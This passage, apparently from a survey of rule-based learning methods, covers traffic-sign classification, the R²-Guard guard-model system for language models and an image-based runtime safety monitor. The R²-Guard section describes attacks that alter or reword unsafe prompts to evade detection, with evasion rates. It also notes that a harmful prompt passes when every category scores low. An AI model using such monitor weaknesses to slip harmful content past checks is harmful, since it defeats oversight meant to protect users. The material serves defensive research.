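Most of the improvement over the earlier methods comes from comparing directions with the cosine. The other three terms add nothing on TT100K and about three percentage points on MTSD, which has more classes and more variety within each class. On photographs of animals and birds, the full method does no better overall than Relabel. Ruiz and Serrat suggest that a hierarchy helps more when related classes look alike, which is true of prohibition signs but not of carnivores.

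Accepting only 70% of familiar signs would be impractical in a car. When the network classified 90% of familiar signs correctly, it put 75% of novel signs under the right parent on TT100K but only 24% on MTSD. These figures understate how often it detected that a sign was new, because a novel sign placed under the wrong parent counts as a failure.

### Combining harm categories with rules

Relations between categories can also help monitors for language models. A guard model estimates whether a user's prompt or a model's answer is unsafe. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) combines the scores of several existing guard models through logical rules. Some rules link a category to the final verdict, such as "self-harm implies unsafe", and others link one category to another, such as "self-harm instructions implies self-harm".

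Suppose a user asks for self-harm instructions in roundabout language. The guard models give probabilities of 0.7 for "instructions", 0.5 for "self-harm" and 0.4 for "unsafe", so a threshold of 0.5 on the last score would let the prompt through. R²-Guard then takes these steps:

1. It lists all eight combinations of true and false for the three statements.
2. It calculates each combination's probability as if the statements were independent, just as the semantic loss does.
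3. It multiplies that probability by e^w for every rule the combination obeys, where w is the rule's weight.
4. It divides the total for the combinations where "unsafe" is true by the total for all eight.

With a weight of 2 for both rules, breaking a rule makes a combination e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely relative to the others. Dividing every value by the same constant doesn't affect the answer, so the last column leaves combinations that obey both rules unchanged:

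| Instructions | Self-harm | Unsafe | Probability | Rule broken | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.14 | none | 0.140 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.21 | self-harm implies unsafe | 0.028 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.14 | instructions implies self-harm | 0.019 |
| yes | no | no | 0.21 | instructions implies self-harm | 0.028 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.06 | none | 0.060 |
| no | yes | no | 0.09 | self-harm implies unsafe | 0.012 |
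| no | no | yes | 0.06 | none | 0.060 |
| no | no | no | 0.09 | none | 0.090 |

The "unsafe" rows add up to 0.279 and all the rows to about 0.438, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.40 to 0.64. Without the rule that links the two categories, it would rise only to 0.54. In Kang and Li's own example, the rules raise the probability from 0.48 to 0.63. If the weights were large enough to exclude every combination that breaks a rule, the adjusted values would sum to the weighted model count inside the semantic loss.

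The number of combinations doubles with every added category. A faster version splits the categories into related groups and handles one group at a time. It was about as accurate as the full version and took 6% of the reasoning time. Kang and Li can also learn the weights without labelled text, using randomly generated scores. In their tests, this worked about as well as learning from real examples.

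They tested R²-Guard on six collections of safe and unsafe text. The first three columns below give the area under the precision–recall curve, and the last gives the share of unsafe prompts detected after attackers had altered them to avoid detection. LlamaGuard and ToxicChat-T5 are guard models without rules. The third row takes the highest category score from the same guard models that R²-Guard uses:

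| Monitor | Average of six collections | ToxicChat | TwinSafety | Altered prompts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 0.772 | 0.698 | 0.737 | 61.9% |
| ToxicChat-T5 | 0.776 | 0.885 | 0.607 | 40.5% |
| Highest score | 0.816 | 0.882 | 0.653 | 74.7% |
| R²-Guard | 0.869 | 0.903 | 0.758 | 98.7% |

The comparison with the highest-score method is the fairest, because both methods start from the same guard models. Kang and Li emphasise R²-Guard's 30.2% improvement over LlamaGuard on ToxicChat, but ToxicChat-T5 did nearly as well there. R²-Guard's lead over the highest-score method was larger on TwinSafety, which Kang and Li built from pairs of similar prompts. One pair is about how to kill everyone with only knives, first in the video game Counter-Strike and then in a village.

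The result for altered prompts is harder to interpret. That test used only unsafe prompts and a fixed threshold of 0.5, so it couldn't measure false alarms. When its weight is positive, a rule such as "self-harm implies unsafe" can only raise the probability of "unsafe", so part of the gain may come from higher scores in general. Two other attacks, which use a language model to reword the prompt, reduced R²-Guard's detection rate to 58% and 38%, compared with 56% and 28% for the highest score. Some of the reworded prompts were less harmful than the originals, so not all of the misses were real.

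Kang and Li acknowledge that people must define the categories and write the rules. The rules also depend on at least one guard model detecting a sign of harm. If every category gets a low score, the outputs are consistent with the rules and a harmful prompt passes.

### Safety rules over time

Some safety rules cover several time steps, such as "the road ahead has been clear for the last 16 steps". *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates from images how far such rules are from being violated, and gives a lower bound on that margin with a statistical guarantee.

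Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from pedestrians, and its distances over four steps are 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6 metres. The margin at each step is the distance minus 1 metre, which gives 1.1, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.6. If the rule must hold at every step, its overall margin is the smallest of these, −0.1, and the negative value means the robot has broken the rule. If the rule must hold at least once, its overall margin is the largest, 1.1. As in Gödel logic, "and" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" takes the larger.

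The *semantic basis* is a list of margins for chosen simple rules. In the experiments, it covered seven conditions, such as having enough space in front. Each condition had an "always" and an "at least once" version over five lengths of time, which makes 70 margins. The monitor can use minimum and maximum to evaluate any combination of the simple rules joined by "and" or "or", so engineers can change the safety rule without retraining the network. Storing the seven conditions' margins for the current step and the previous 16 would instead take 119 numbers.

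Hoxha and colleagues prove that no representation with less information can support all these combinations. The monitor must be able to evaluate each simple rule on its own, so any sufficient representation has to determine that rule's margin.

The network can overestimate the margin, and conformal calibration corrects for this. The researchers run the trained network on separate examples with known margins and record each overestimate. With 1,000 examples and a target of 90%, they take the 901st smallest overestimate as the *radius*. The monitor subtracts the radius from every new estimate to get a lower bound. If an estimate is 0.80 and the radius is 0.56, the lower bound is 0.24 and the monitor certifies the rule as satisfied. With a radius of 2.25, the bound would be −1.45 and the monitor would report "uncertain".

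They compared this with a "rolling" monitor, which estimates only the seven current margins at each step and stores them. That is an easier task for the network, but a rule over 16 steps then depends on 17 separate estimates, and the radius has to cover the worst of them. The semantic-basis monitor estimates the margin for the whole period directly and needs to cover only that error. For the rule that the space in front was always sufficient, the radii were:

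| Test | Steps back | Semantic basis | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated crossing | 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Simulated crossing | 4 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Simulated crossing | 16 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| Waymo | 1 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Waymo | 4 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Waymo | 16 | 1.91 | 2.94 |

In the simulated test, a robot crossed the paths of three pedestrians. At 16 steps, the semantic basis gave a radius one quarter the size of the rolling monitor's and certified 87% of moments as safe, compared with 60% for the rolling monitor. The second test used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, where 16 steps last 1.6 seconds. The semantic basis certified 86% of moments in that test, and the rolling monitor 74%. The monitor received small overhead drawings of the traffic, not images from the cars' cameras, so the test leaves out much of the difficulty of real perception.

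The 90% guarantee in these comparisons applies to one randomly chosen moment in a drive. A stronger version covers every moment of the drive at once, and using it reversed the ranking on the Waymo data. For the 16-step rule, the radius was 8.78 with the semantic basis and 4.27 with the rolling monitor.

Neither version guarantees 90% reliability in dangerous moments. One Waymo rule held 96% of the time, and the semantic-basis monitor was correct in 98.5% of the cases it certified as safe for that rule. But it also certified as safe 31.9% of the moments when the rule was broken, compared with 10.4% for the rolling monitor. These moments were too rare to affect the overall figures much.

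The guarantee also assumes that new drives are statistically similar to the calibration drives. Unfamiliar situations can break that assumption, and the monitor has no separate check for them.
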